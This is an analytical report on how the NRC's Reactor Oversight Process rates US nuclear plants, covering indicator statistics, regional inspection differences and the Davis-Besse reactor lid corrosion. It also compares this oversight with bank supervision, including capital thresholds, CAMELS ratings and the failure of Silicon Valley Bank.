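The White threshold depends on having many plants, because the NRC needed industry-wide performance data to tell which values were unusual. A limit that 95% of reactors meet would mean little if there were five reactors instead of the current 95, since 5% of five is less than one reactor.

The number of events also matters because counts vary by chance. If a reactor is critical for exactly 7,000 hours a year and scrams occur independently at a constant average rate of *m* a year, the chance of exactly *k* scrams in a year is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*! (the Poisson distribution). White begins above 3.0, so this reactor stays Green with three scrams and turns White with four.

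| True average rate per year | Chance of staying Green | Chance of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 56.7% |

If one scram a year is normal, a sound reactor crosses the indicator's threshold by chance in about 2% of years. The indicator misses a doubling of the true rate in about 86% of years and a quadrupling in 43%. The NRC checks the indicator every quarter, which gives chance runs of few or many scrams more opportunities to appear, but the windows overlap, so each check adds little new information.

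A White is also hard to interpret. If 90 of the 95 reactors have a true rate of 1 and the other five have doubled to 2, the 90 will produce about 1.7 Whites a year and the five about 0.7, so roughly seven in ten Whites will come from reactors that haven't changed. That is tolerable when a White leads only to a modest extra inspection, but a White would be a poor basis for closing a plant.

A fourth unplanned scram can trigger a supplemental NRC inspection. An NRC chart that Lochbaum reproduced in 2016 shows the indicator for Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey turning White that spring, after the reactor's fourth unplanned scram. The supplemental inspection is meant to determine whether the plant had declined or just had a bad year, which the chart doesn't show.

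A lower limit would catch more declines but raise more false alarms. If three scrams were enough for a White, the indicator would detect a doubling of the scram rate from 1 to 2 a year in about 32% of years, but a sound reactor would also get a White in 8% of years. Across 95 sound reactors, there would be seven or eight false alarms a year instead of about two.

Counting over three years helps somewhat. With a limit of eight scrams in that time, a sound reactor would have about a 1% chance of crossing the limit, compared with 26% for one whose scram rate had doubled. But the regulator would have to wait up to three years for the result.

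Pooling scram counts across reactors works better if the reactors all change together. Five reactors that each normally have one scram a year would have ten or more between them in about 3% of years. If every rate doubled, they would reach ten in about 54% of years. A pooled count doesn't show which reactor has declined, though, and one bad reactor would barely affect it.

For rarer events, even a large fleet may not provide enough data. If an event has a 1% yearly chance at each of 95 reactors, the fleet will have none in about 39% of years. If the risk doubles everywhere, it will still have none in 15%. A year without an event is therefore weak evidence of safety. An industry of five firms, each with the same 1% chance, would expect one event every 20 years, so its regulator would have to rely on inspection and on warning signs that occur more often.

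### Findings that depended on the region

Inspection findings are meant to cover what the indicators miss, but they depend on inspectors' judgement. The table draws on *Nuclear Power* (2013), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the NRC's four regions from 2000 to 2012. Lesser findings are Green findings and the mildest violations handled by traditional enforcement.

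| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Lesser findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Lesser findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| More serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Plants with a cross-cutting issue at some time, 2001–2012 | 71% | 39% | 94% | 86% |

The West had the fewest reactors but the highest number of lesser findings. GAO reported that the West's rate of these findings per inspection hour was more than 3.5 times the Southeast's, but GAO had divided by the number of reactors twice. Without the second division, the rate was still 2.3 times as high.

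NRC officials offered several explanations for the regional difference, and GAO tested those it had data for. The regions spent fairly similar hours inspecting each reactor. Time under increased oversight didn't explain the difference, and neither did age, since reactors in the Southeast were on average about five years older than those in the West. The data did fit the explanation that companies running several plants could share what they learned. Such companies owned 94% of reactors in the Southeast, compared with 24% in the West. GAO couldn't test another explanation, the quality of maintenance, because the data weren't readily available.

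The plants may have differed, but the rate of serious findings was only slightly higher in the West than in the Southeast. If plants in the West had been much worse, that rate should have been much higher. Headquarters reviewed serious findings, while the regions had more freedom with lesser ones. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that their region pursued lesser findings more aggressively. Regional managers interpreted the criteria differently, and a region could report related problems as one finding or several.

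These differences mattered because the NRC counts findings when it looks for cross-cutting issues. A plant in the Midwest was more than twice as likely as one in the Southeast to have such an issue. Some of that gap may have come from the regional office rather than the plant.

Comparable grades require the same grading method, but that method can properly give similar faults different grades. NRC officials described two plants where similar faults had disabled pumps that supply cooling water. One finding was Green and the other White, because the faults affected safety differently at the two plants.

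GAO recommended a full analysis of the causes, which the NRC had never done. CBS News reported that the agency defended its objectivity but acknowledged the differences and promised to look into them. NRC staff then ran table-top exercises to see how each region handled very minor problems. The exercises confirmed that the regions applied some guidance differently, according to *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), an NRC article republished by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire.

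### What is "more than minor"?

Much of the disagreement was over which faults were too small to record as findings and which were Green findings. The NRC calls the test for this the "more than minor" screen. In 2015 it trained inspectors to apply the test more consistently, and the regions' numbers moved closer together. But the NRC gave the training only once, and King noted that the effect diminishes as inspectors leave.

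The training was one of several reasons the number of Green findings began to fall that year. In 2017 the NRC also changed its rules on imposing new requirements, and in 2019 it rewrote its examples of minor faults. Findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again from 2021 to 2024. A reader who used Green findings to measure safety would conclude that plants improved rapidly until 2020 and then got worse.

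Self-revealed findings provide a check on this, because they come from faults that affected equipment or operation and depend less on how inspectors read the test. They fell by 25 to 50% over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. Findings identified by inspectors fell much more sharply from 2015 to 2020 and rose more afterwards. The pandemic and the way inspectors read the test therefore account for much of this fall and rise, so King relied less on Green findings than on other data when arguing for fewer inspections.

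Under the stricter test the Commission adopted in 2026, a mistake is more than minor if it causes a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown), but minor if it could only make a future scram more likely. The NRC expects this to produce fewer Green findings and more consistent reporting. Inspectors will probably agree more often about whether a reactor shut down than about whether a mistake could have led to a shutdown.

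The drawback is that Green findings become more of a lagging indicator. Before the change, they could give early warning of problems such as a badly maintained valve that hadn't yet caused trouble. Counts from before and after the change also measure different things, so they don't form a continuous series. King acknowledged that fewer findings might affect the search for cross-cutting issues. The same conduct will now produce fewer findings, leaving a plant further from the number needed to identify a cross-cutting theme.

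### When people manage the number

An indicator can change the behaviour it measures. When the Reactor Oversight Process began, industry representatives objected to counting scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) that operators start by hand. An operator who sees a pump failing may shut the reactor down as a precaution. If that adds to the plant's count, the operator has a reason to wait.

The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months and reported the results in a notice to licensees (NRC, 2002). It kept the existing indicator because the new one would probably have missed some scrams, and fixing that would have made the rules more complicated. The incentive to wait therefore remains, but automatic scrams count too, so waiting helps the plant's record only if the reactor recovers without one.

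A regulator can benefit when plants game an indicator, as the drill indicator shows. A plant with 6 failures in 50 attempts has a success rate of 88%, which is White. If it schedules more drills and succeeds in 20 more attempts, the rate rises to 91% and the indicator turns Green. NRC staff considered limiting the number of attempts that count, but decided against it because they wanted plants to practice more.

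A plant might use the same well-rehearsed team for every drill or exercise, so a second indicator measures the percentage of key emergency staff who have taken part in one in the past two years. It turns White below 80%. Participation counts only if the drill's results also count towards the success rate, so a plant can't raise its participation figure with easy practice sessions that it leaves out of the success rate.

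The indicator for unplanned power changes is easier to avoid. It counts reductions of more than 20% of full power that begin within 72 hours of finding a problem. A plant could wait until the fourth day to reduce power, which would keep a faulty component running at high power for longer.

### When nearly every indicator is Green

King reported that the average yearly number of indicators above Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in the previous 15 years. With far fewer above Green, the indicators no longer help much to tell plants apart. The White threshold was based on data from the 1990s and was meant to pick out roughly the worst 5% of plants.

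Better performance also makes the scram indicator less sensitive. If the normal rate falls from 1 scram a year to 0.5, a reactor whose rate then doubles is back at 1, and the indicator will miss the increase in about 98% of years. Lowering the limit by one scram would raise the yearly chance of detection only from 2% to 8%.

In March 2000 the NRC lowered the White threshold for unplanned power changes from 8 to 6 after reviewing historical data. But if it kept adjusting limits to mark the worst 5%, some plants would always be White, however safe the industry became, and licensees would have less reason to trust the thresholds. With fixed thresholds, plants can leave White by improving, but eventually the thresholds no longer distinguish between plants.

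In 2025 NRC staff set out to replace the indicators with ones that covered more of each cornerstone, and then to cut inspections in the areas the new ones covered. After meetings with the industry, they concluded that a complete revision wouldn't bring the expected benefits. Industry representatives had told them that the NRC could plan inspections using plant data it already had access to, without creating new indicators. The existing indicators may also have seemed a poor model, since every result above Green in the past ten years had involved the kind of plant upset that inspectors already examine individually.

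NRC staff decided to review the indicators one at a time from January 2026 and turned to the inspection program instead. The NRC therefore reduced inspections without the better indicators that were supposed to justify the reduction. Access to plant data doesn't fully replace those indicators. An indicator has a published formula and a preset limit, so licensees and the public can both work out what a result means. The meaning of other plant data depends on which numbers NRC staff choose to examine and how they interpret them.

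## Has the nuclear system caught declining plants in time?

The record is mixed. US reactors as a group have had fewer serious problems since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000, and its ratings showed decline at Palo Verde in Arizona before the owner would admit it. But at Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid ate a hole in the lid of a reactor that had only Green ratings. Two other reactors had clean ratings for ten years and later fell to Column 4 of the Action Matrix.

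### Fewer problems across the industry

King supported the 2026 inspection cuts with four trends.

| Measure | Change | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors per year | Down about 60% | 2000 to 2024 |
| Scrams per year | Down by roughly half | 2000–2004 and the years since 2020 |
| Findings above Green per year | Down about 70% | 2000–2014 and the years since 2015 |
| Indicators above Green per year | Down 86% | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 |

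An accident precursor is an equipment fault or a plant upset, such as a loss of off-site power, that meets the NRC's criteria for raising the risk of a serious accident. The precursor trend is the strongest of the four because those criteria have changed little since 2000. Scrams are easy to count, but their number rose slightly near the end of the period.

The fall in findings is harder to interpret. King attributed some of it to changed thresholds for security findings and much of it to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. If a plant adds a second backup pump, a failure of the first adds less risk, so poor maintenance that once led to a White finding may lead only to a Green one. The plant is safer, but its maintenance may be no better, and the NRC relies on that maintenance when it leaves a licensee to fix its own problems.

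Thirteen reactors closed during the period, and four started or restarted. King found essentially the same trends after dividing by the number of operating reactors. This corrects for the smaller fleet, but the average would still improve if the worst plants closed and the rest stayed the same. Closures probably explain only a small part of the improvement, because the 13 closed reactors, out of more than 100, would have had to produce most of the precursors to account for a 60% fall.

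The trends can't show how much of the improvement came from the oversight. All operating reactors joined the new system at the same time, so there is no comparison group. King's figures start that year, so they don't show whether safety was already improving. King also credited better maintenance and extra safety equipment, and acknowledged that the trends couldn't be used to calculate exactly how many inspection hours the NRC needs. The plants also improved under nearly full inspection, so their record is weak evidence of how they will perform after the 2026 cuts.

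An industry average can hide one plant's decline, so the records of individual plants are a better test. The most important case is Davis-Besse.

### A hole in the reactor lid

The fuel in a reactor like Davis-Besse's sits in a steel vessel under a steel lid. Davis-Besse's lid was more than 6 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining, and 69 tubes for the control rods passed through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Dry boric acid does little harm to the lid's carbon steel, but a wet solution can eat away several inches a year.

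In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked tube when it tipped to one side, even though the 6 inches of steel around it should have held it in place. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes how acid leaking through the crack had dissolved the steel down to the lining, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. The lining alone had been holding in the reactor's pressure, which it wasn't designed to do.

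The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated in 2004 that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

### What the owner's staff missed

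The corrosion had continued for at least four years. During that time the leak left signs around the plant, and staff at FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, dealt with each one without finding the cause.

| Sign | Before the problem | During the leak | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water lost from unidentified leaks | About 0.06 gallons a minute | Up to 0.8 in 1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 | Repaired the valve and accepted the remaining leakage |
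| Acid on the air coolers in the reactor building | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | Made cleaning a routine job |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Monitors out of action hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002, with rust in the filters | Took air samples elsewhere and installed extra air filters |

The leakage never exceeded the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, so neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC pursued it, even though after the valve repair it was at least twice its old level. Comparing the leakage with the plant's own past levels would have given more warning than the limit did. The radiation monitors, which were part of the leak detection system, kept failing, so FirstEnergy asked the NRC to relax a requirement that could force a shutdown. The NRC agreed in November 1999.

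Staff also had chances to find the damage directly when they inspected the lid during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but they left some acid on it each time. They worked through small openings, and in 1996 an engineer estimated that they could inspect only 50 to 60% of the surface. FirstEnergy had considered larger openings in 1990 but cancelled the work two years later. Staff proposed larger openings again in 1994, and the company postponed the work at least 11 times.

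By 2000 some of the deposits were red or brown, a sign of corroding steel. A videotape of that year's inspection shows workers astonished by the "mountains" of acid. A crew washed the lid, but after the first day somebody removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge. Acid remained near the centre, but the job was recorded as "performed without deviations".

FirstEnergy had already seen this acid corrode another part of the cooling system in 1998, when it dissolved one nut completely and most of a second. The NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation, and the company's response included a one-hour training session. In May 2001 a FirstEnergy engineer told an industry workshop that staff had failed to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, but the same kind of deposit was still on the reactor lid.

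The plant's corrective action program failed even though staff had recorded the problem. They wrote a report on the lid deposits in 1996, left it open for nearly three years and closed it partly because they assumed dry acid would do no harm. NRC investigators also found that staff sometimes kept problems out of the program because whoever reported a problem often had to solve it. FirstEnergy had cut its engineering staff by 44% between 1991 and 2001, so the remaining engineers had little time for extra work. Employees may therefore have good reasons not to report problems, even when the licensee has good reasons to want honest reports.

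### What the NRC knew

Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings since the Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000. NRC inspectors had seen many of the signs but hadn't connected them. One inspector based at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000 but didn't follow up or tell his supervisor. A FirstEnergy official told investigators he had shown an inspector photographs of the rust. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant and would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the lid before restarting.

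NRC inspectors had also examined the corrective action program, and in March 2001 they reported that the plant was properly identifying, evaluating and resolving problems. But in August 2002 the NRC told FirstEnergy that the reactor couldn't restart until the company had fixed that program. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) pointed out the reversal in its 2011 review of the first decade, *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*. This is troubling for any system that relies on self-assessment, because the inspectors were supposed to determine whether the NRC could trust the plant's own checks, and they reached the wrong conclusion.

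Davis-Besse's good reputation made discovery less likely. Its NRC regional office had inspector vacancies and was busy with plants that had known problems. In 1999 Davis-Besse received far fewer inspection hours than other single-reactor plants in the region. UCS pointed out that fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant was doing well. The Reactor Oversight Process partly remedies this by setting a fixed minimum of inspection for every plant.

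But the new process also made the signs harder to see. Before 2000, several NRC inspection reports had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust. Under the new rules, inspectors reported only matters they considered more than minor, and the leak disappeared from their reports. The NRC raised that threshold again in 2026, so similar small signs would now be even less likely to appear in a public report.

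The case shows that a reactor could come close to a serious accident without leaving Column 1. It doesn't show that the Reactor Oversight Process was worse than the system it replaced, because the old ratings had also been favourable and the new process was only two years old when workers found the hole.

### How the damage came to light

Cracks at another plant, not Davis-Besse's rating, led to the inspection that exposed the hole. In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in tubes that pass through one of its reactor lids. That August the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait.

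FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor but accepted a compromise, and the reactor shut down on February 16. GAO hired three nuclear engineering professors to examine the risk estimate behind that decision, and they found that it was flawed and understated the danger. Even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

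Information from one plant led to a discovery at another. This is a considerable advantage of having many similar reactors under one regulator, but it helps a plant only when another has already found the same kind of fault.

### What changed afterwards

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the shutdown and preparations for restart cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company replaced the reactor's lid and the plant's management. When the NRC allowed the reactor to restart in March 2004, it required an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

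The NRC's investigators made 51 recommendations, and its senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough inspections of reactor lids, trained its inspectors to recognise acid damage and revised its guidance for checking how plants handle their own problems. But by March 2004, more than half of the planned actions were still incomplete.

GAO thought these measures would make another corroded lid unlikely but might not catch a different problem. It recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety and specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC rejected both, saying that its shutdown guidance was sufficient and that collecting the early signs would involve it in managing the plants. In a letter to GAO, it also complained that the draft report was unbalanced.

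GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to analyse data for changes in an operator's performance, without telling the operator how to run the plant. That seems workable, since the NRC could have compared Davis-Besse's leakage with its earlier level without managing the plant. Deciding which changes matter is harder, because licensees write several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only some of them.

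### Plants where the ratings gave a warning

At the three-reactor Palo Verde plant, the ratings worked more as the NRC intended. When the ratings first fell, the owner, Arizona Public Service, blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. The lower rating led to extra inspections, which found more problems. The plant dropped through Column 3 to Column 4, and the company replaced its senior managers. The new managers worked on the problems instead of disputing them, and performance recovered.

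UCS called this a success, and it was in the sense that the NRC found the decline and kept increasing the pressure until the owner acted. But the milder responses in Columns 2 and 3 weren't enough, and each of the three reactors spent more than four years of the first decade outside Column 1. The extra inspection at Column 2 also undermined the owner's claim that the events were isolated, which is a reason to worry about the 2026 credit for White findings that licensees identify themselves.

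Fort Calhoun in Nebraska was also rated as weak well before its long shutdown. It spent 47.5% of the first decade outside Column 1, and was then shut from April 2011 to December 2013. Years of extra attention didn't prevent the shutdown.

### How long do reactors stay in each column?

UCS averaged the ratings over the first 40 quarters of the Reactor Oversight Process.

| Column | Average number of reactors | Share of reactors |
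|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78% |
| 2 | 17 | 17% |
| 3 | 4 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

These averages are for the number of reactors in each column, not how often reactors entered it. At the time, a finding normally counted for at least a year, so with an average of 23 reactors outside Column 1, probably no more than about 23 a year were leaving Column 1.

Some reactors stayed outside Column 1 for much longer than a year. Oconee Unit 1 spent 27 of the 40 quarters there, and seven reactors spent at least half the decade there. The 20 reactors with the worst records made up about a fifth of the fleet but accounted for about two-fifths of all the time outside Column 1. UCS objected that good oversight should also get problems fixed quickly, and that the NRC was letting weak plants stay outside Column 1 too long.

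Reactors have spent less time in the higher columns since then. The average column in the UCS figures is about 1.3. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by an anti-nuclear group, gives an average of 1.22 from late 2000 through 2023, so the average after 2010 must have been below 1.2. The decline agrees with King's trends but isn't independent support for them, because the columns are based on the same findings and indicators.

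### Do good ratings last?

The two sets of ratings show roughly how well a reactor's record in the first decade predicted its later one. UCS listed ten reactors that had stayed in Column 1 for all 40 quarters. Six of them, including both reactors at Catawba in South Carolina, hardly left it over the next 13 years.

Two others, Unit 2 at Arkansas Nuclear One and the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, did very badly and fell to Column 4. By the end of 2023 they were among the 12 reactors with the worst averages since 2000, even though those averages included their perfect first decade. On average, ten reactors picked at random would include about one of the worst 12.

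| Reactor | Time outside Column 1 in the first decade | Average column, late 2000 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Catawba 1 | None | 1.01 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | None | 1.49 |
| Pilgrim | None | 1.69 |
| Surry 1 | 42.5% | 1.19 |
| Braidwood 1 | 42.5% | 1.18 |
| Fort Calhoun | 47.5% | 2.28 |

The average for Arkansas Nuclear One 2 implies that the reactor spent at least four years outside Column 1 after 2010, even if all of that time was in Column 4. By contrast, early problems account for nearly all of the averages for Surry 1 in Virginia and Braidwood 1 in Illinois, so those two reactors must have had very little trouble later.

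A poor rating that isn't followed by trouble may mean the system worked, since the extra inspection is supposed to prevent trouble. Clean ratings are a better test because reactors in Column 1 get no extra inspection. But Arkansas Nuclear One 2 and Pilgrim may both have been well run throughout the first decade and declined afterwards. Their records are therefore better evidence that a good reputation goes out of date than that the early ratings were wrong. A regulator deciding how lightly to inspect a plant still has reason not to rely on its past record for long.

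### Do staff shortages affect the ratings?

UCS suspected that the NRC sometimes adjusted ratings to suit the number of inspectors available. Licensees' indicators were Green more than 99% of the time, so the columns depended almost entirely on findings, and the NRC decided how to grade findings and when to close them. Lochbaum, who wrote the review, said NRC insiders had told him that staff wanted to grade one fault Yellow, but managers made it Green because they had no inspectors to spare for the follow-up.

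He also noticed that each of the four regions had an average of five or six reactors outside Column 1, which might suggest that a regional office could handle no more. This is weak evidence, because regions with similar plants and honest grading could easily produce the same pattern. The regions had between 21 and 32 reactors each, so the share outside Column 1 ranged only from about 19 to 25%. UCS called its own evidence circumstantial and anecdotal, and asked the NRC to investigate by comparing the timing of findings with the demands on its inspectors.

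### Better than the old ratings?

Despite these criticisms, UCS concluded that the first decade had been more good than bad. In 2016 Lochbaum called the Reactor Oversight Process far superior to the systems before it, partly because the NRC now rated plants every quarter. The old Watch List had also done little to get plants repaired. Dresden in Illinois, for example, was on it for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

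Lochbaum also found that under the old system, more than three dozen reactors had closed for over a year while their owners corrected accumulated safety problems, an average of nearly two a year. In the first 16 years of the new system, only two had. He recognised that the drop might mean the NRC had become less willing to keep unsafe plants closed, or that owners were fixing problems before they piled up. The fall in accident precursors favours the second explanation, because a more lenient regulator would not by itself make dangerous events less common.

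## What happened when other industries tried it?

US regulators have tried parts of this arrangement in banking, aviation, workplace safety and medical software, with mixed results. Banking law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but by then a loss is often unavoidable. Airline crews report their own mistakes because the aviation regulator has promised to treat them leniently, yet the same regulator relied on Boeing's engineers to check a design that led to two crashes. Employers with good injury records can skip routine workplace inspections, and some kept that privilege after workers died. Regulators ended their attempt to rate medical software developers before excusing any of them from a review.

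### Capital thresholds for banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many failing lenders stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires harsher measures in each lower category. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, is meant to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund.

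A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Regulators measure capital with several ratios, and a bank has to meet all the minimums to stay in a category. The table shows two of the ratios, with limits that took effect in 2015. The risk-based ratio divides total capital by assets weighted for risk. The leverage ratio divides the most reliable capital by unweighted assets.

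| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must do more, such as making it sell shares or replace directors |
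| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used, but tangible equity is 2% of assets or less | Regulators normally take it over within 90 days |

The bottom category leaves regulators much less room to delay than Column 5 of the NRC's Action Matrix, which has no numerical test. But a bank's category depends on when it records its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes depositors $95 million. Its capital is $5 million, or 5% of its assets, so it is well capitalised on the leverage ratio. If borrowers will never repay $4 million of its loans, the bank stays in the top category until it records the loss. Its capital then drops to $1 million, about 1% of its remaining assets, and it falls straight to the bottom category, skipping the steps that were supposed to give it time to recover.

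The system faced no serious test for years, because few banks failed while the economy was growing. From 2007 onwards, more than 300 banks failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through it.

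That comparison leaves out the banks that recovered, so it can't show how many failures the system prevented. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But it was supposed to keep losses down when banks failed, and GAO found no sign that it had.

GAO's explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator, since bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls. GAO built a statistical model to predict which banks would fail within one or two years, and found that loan quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals) were important predictors. These measures were also better at identifying the banks that failed without ever going through prompt corrective action.

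Regulators often knew which banks were weak, so better indicators alone wouldn't have solved the problem. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases the regulators still took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the bank failed or its capital crossed a threshold. GAO recommended that they consider triggers not based on capital, which would require forceful action earlier. The regulators generally agreed, but in 2024 GAO was still asking for such triggers.

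### Ratings that depend on judgement

Bank examiners also give each bank a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then choose an overall score, the composite, which isn't an average of the six. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a composite of 3 generally leads to informal enforcement, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to corrections. A 4 or 5 generally leads to formal enforcement, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine.

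Unlike prompt corrective action, CAMELS lets regulators respond to poor management before it causes losses. But its scores are much less open than the NRC's ratings. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes the scores, which cover more than 8,500 institutions, as highly confidential. Secrecy has a practical justification, since news of a poor score could prompt depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure that examiners feared. But it also prevents outsiders from pressing a regulator that is slow to act.

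### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology companies and the venture capital firms that funded them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

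On March 8, 2023, the bank's parent company announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when the state regulator closed the bank. The first estimate of the cost to the insurance fund was $20 billion, later reduced to about $16.1 billion.

Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the central bank's internal watchdog, shows that examiners gave SVB's capital a 2, a sound rating, in every set of ratings from 2018 until the failure. Capital looked sound because accounting rules let a bank value a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to keep the bond until it matures. A fall in the market price then doesn't reduce the bank's reported capital unless it sells. By the third quarter of 2022, SVB's unrealised losses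 on its investments came to 110% of its capital, so being forced to sell them all would have wiped that capital out. Prompt corrective action never applied to SVB because its reported capital stayed high enough.

The CAMELS ratings had a better chance of catching the problem, because examiners had been criticising the bank for years.

| Date | What examiners had found | What they did about the ratings |
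|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Funding depended on a few kinds of customer, whose deposits could be volatile | Kept liquidity at 1, the best score |
| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing the bank's control of its risks | Kept the composite at 2 and liquidity at 1 |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in its plans for a sudden outflow of deposits | Put off a downgrade to gather more evidence |
| August 2022 | Ineffective oversight by the board of directors | Lowered the composite and management to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
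| November 2022 | Unreliable estimates of the effect of rising interest rates | Proposed lowering market risk to 3, but planned to issue the score in early 2023 |

The bank failed before it received the last of these downgrades. Examiners also planned an informal enforcement action in August 2022, but the Federal Reserve still hadn't issued it seven months later.

Several things slowed them down. The Federal Reserve's own review, in *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, says that examiners kept the management score at 2 because the bank was making good profits and its weak controls hadn't yet caused any losses. The review calls this "a backward-looking perspective". In 2021 SVB grew large enough to move to a more experienced supervisory team, but that team was reluctant to overturn ratings the previous one had issued only months earlier.

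Good ratings also brought lighter inspection, as they had at Davis-Besse. Partly because SVB had the best liquidity score, examiners didn't look closely at how it managed liquidity, and one person typically covered several subjects. The hours examiners spent on SVB fell between 2018 and 2020 while its assets grew. In 2020 the Federal Reserve judged the bank to be at low risk from the pandemic and cancelled five planned examinations. The first thorough liquidity examination, in 2021, found basic weaknesses in every area it covered.

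### Too slow, or looking in the wrong place?

In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) mostly blamed SVB's managers and directors, but admitted that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". GAO traced part of the delay to the Federal Reserve's procedures. The procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including how many of their concerns a bank had yet to resolve, but didn't specify how many unresolved concerns would justify enforcement. SVB had three times as many unresolved concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group.

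Federal Reserve officials replied that strict criteria would limit examiners' ability to deal with new risks. GAO cited a Bank for International Settlements report that partly supported this argument. According to the report, rules can overlook the dangers of an unusual business, but they guarantee a minimum level of supervision and make its consequences predictable. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer criteria, but GAO found in November 2024 that it hadn't yet done so. A 2010 law had also directed the Federal Reserve to set early triggers for large banks, based on other measures besides capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

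Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead argued that examiners spent their time on a long list of demands not aimed at the financial risks that sank SVB, and that the ratings were too subjective to reflect the bank's condition. The record partly supports this. In June 2022, a Federal Reserve surveillance team listed SVB's parent among the institutions with the largest unrealised losses. Two months later, the examiners wrote that the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds reduced some of the risk from its growth.

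But some of the examiners' complaints were about liquidity, and a run on deposits closed the bank. The examiners had identified one of the two dangers but underrated the other. Acting more forcefully on the danger they had identified might have helped, even if they had never understood the other.

A numerical trigger for liquidity wouldn't necessarily have caught SVB either. In 2021 examiners noted that liquid assets made up 51% of its total assets, which looked very safe. A limit on uninsured deposits, or on unrealised losses as a share of capital, would have given a warning, but it is much harder to choose the right measure before a failure than after one.

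Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. Its regulator had raised concerns about the bank's liquidity and management but didn't substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

### The proposed change to CAMELS

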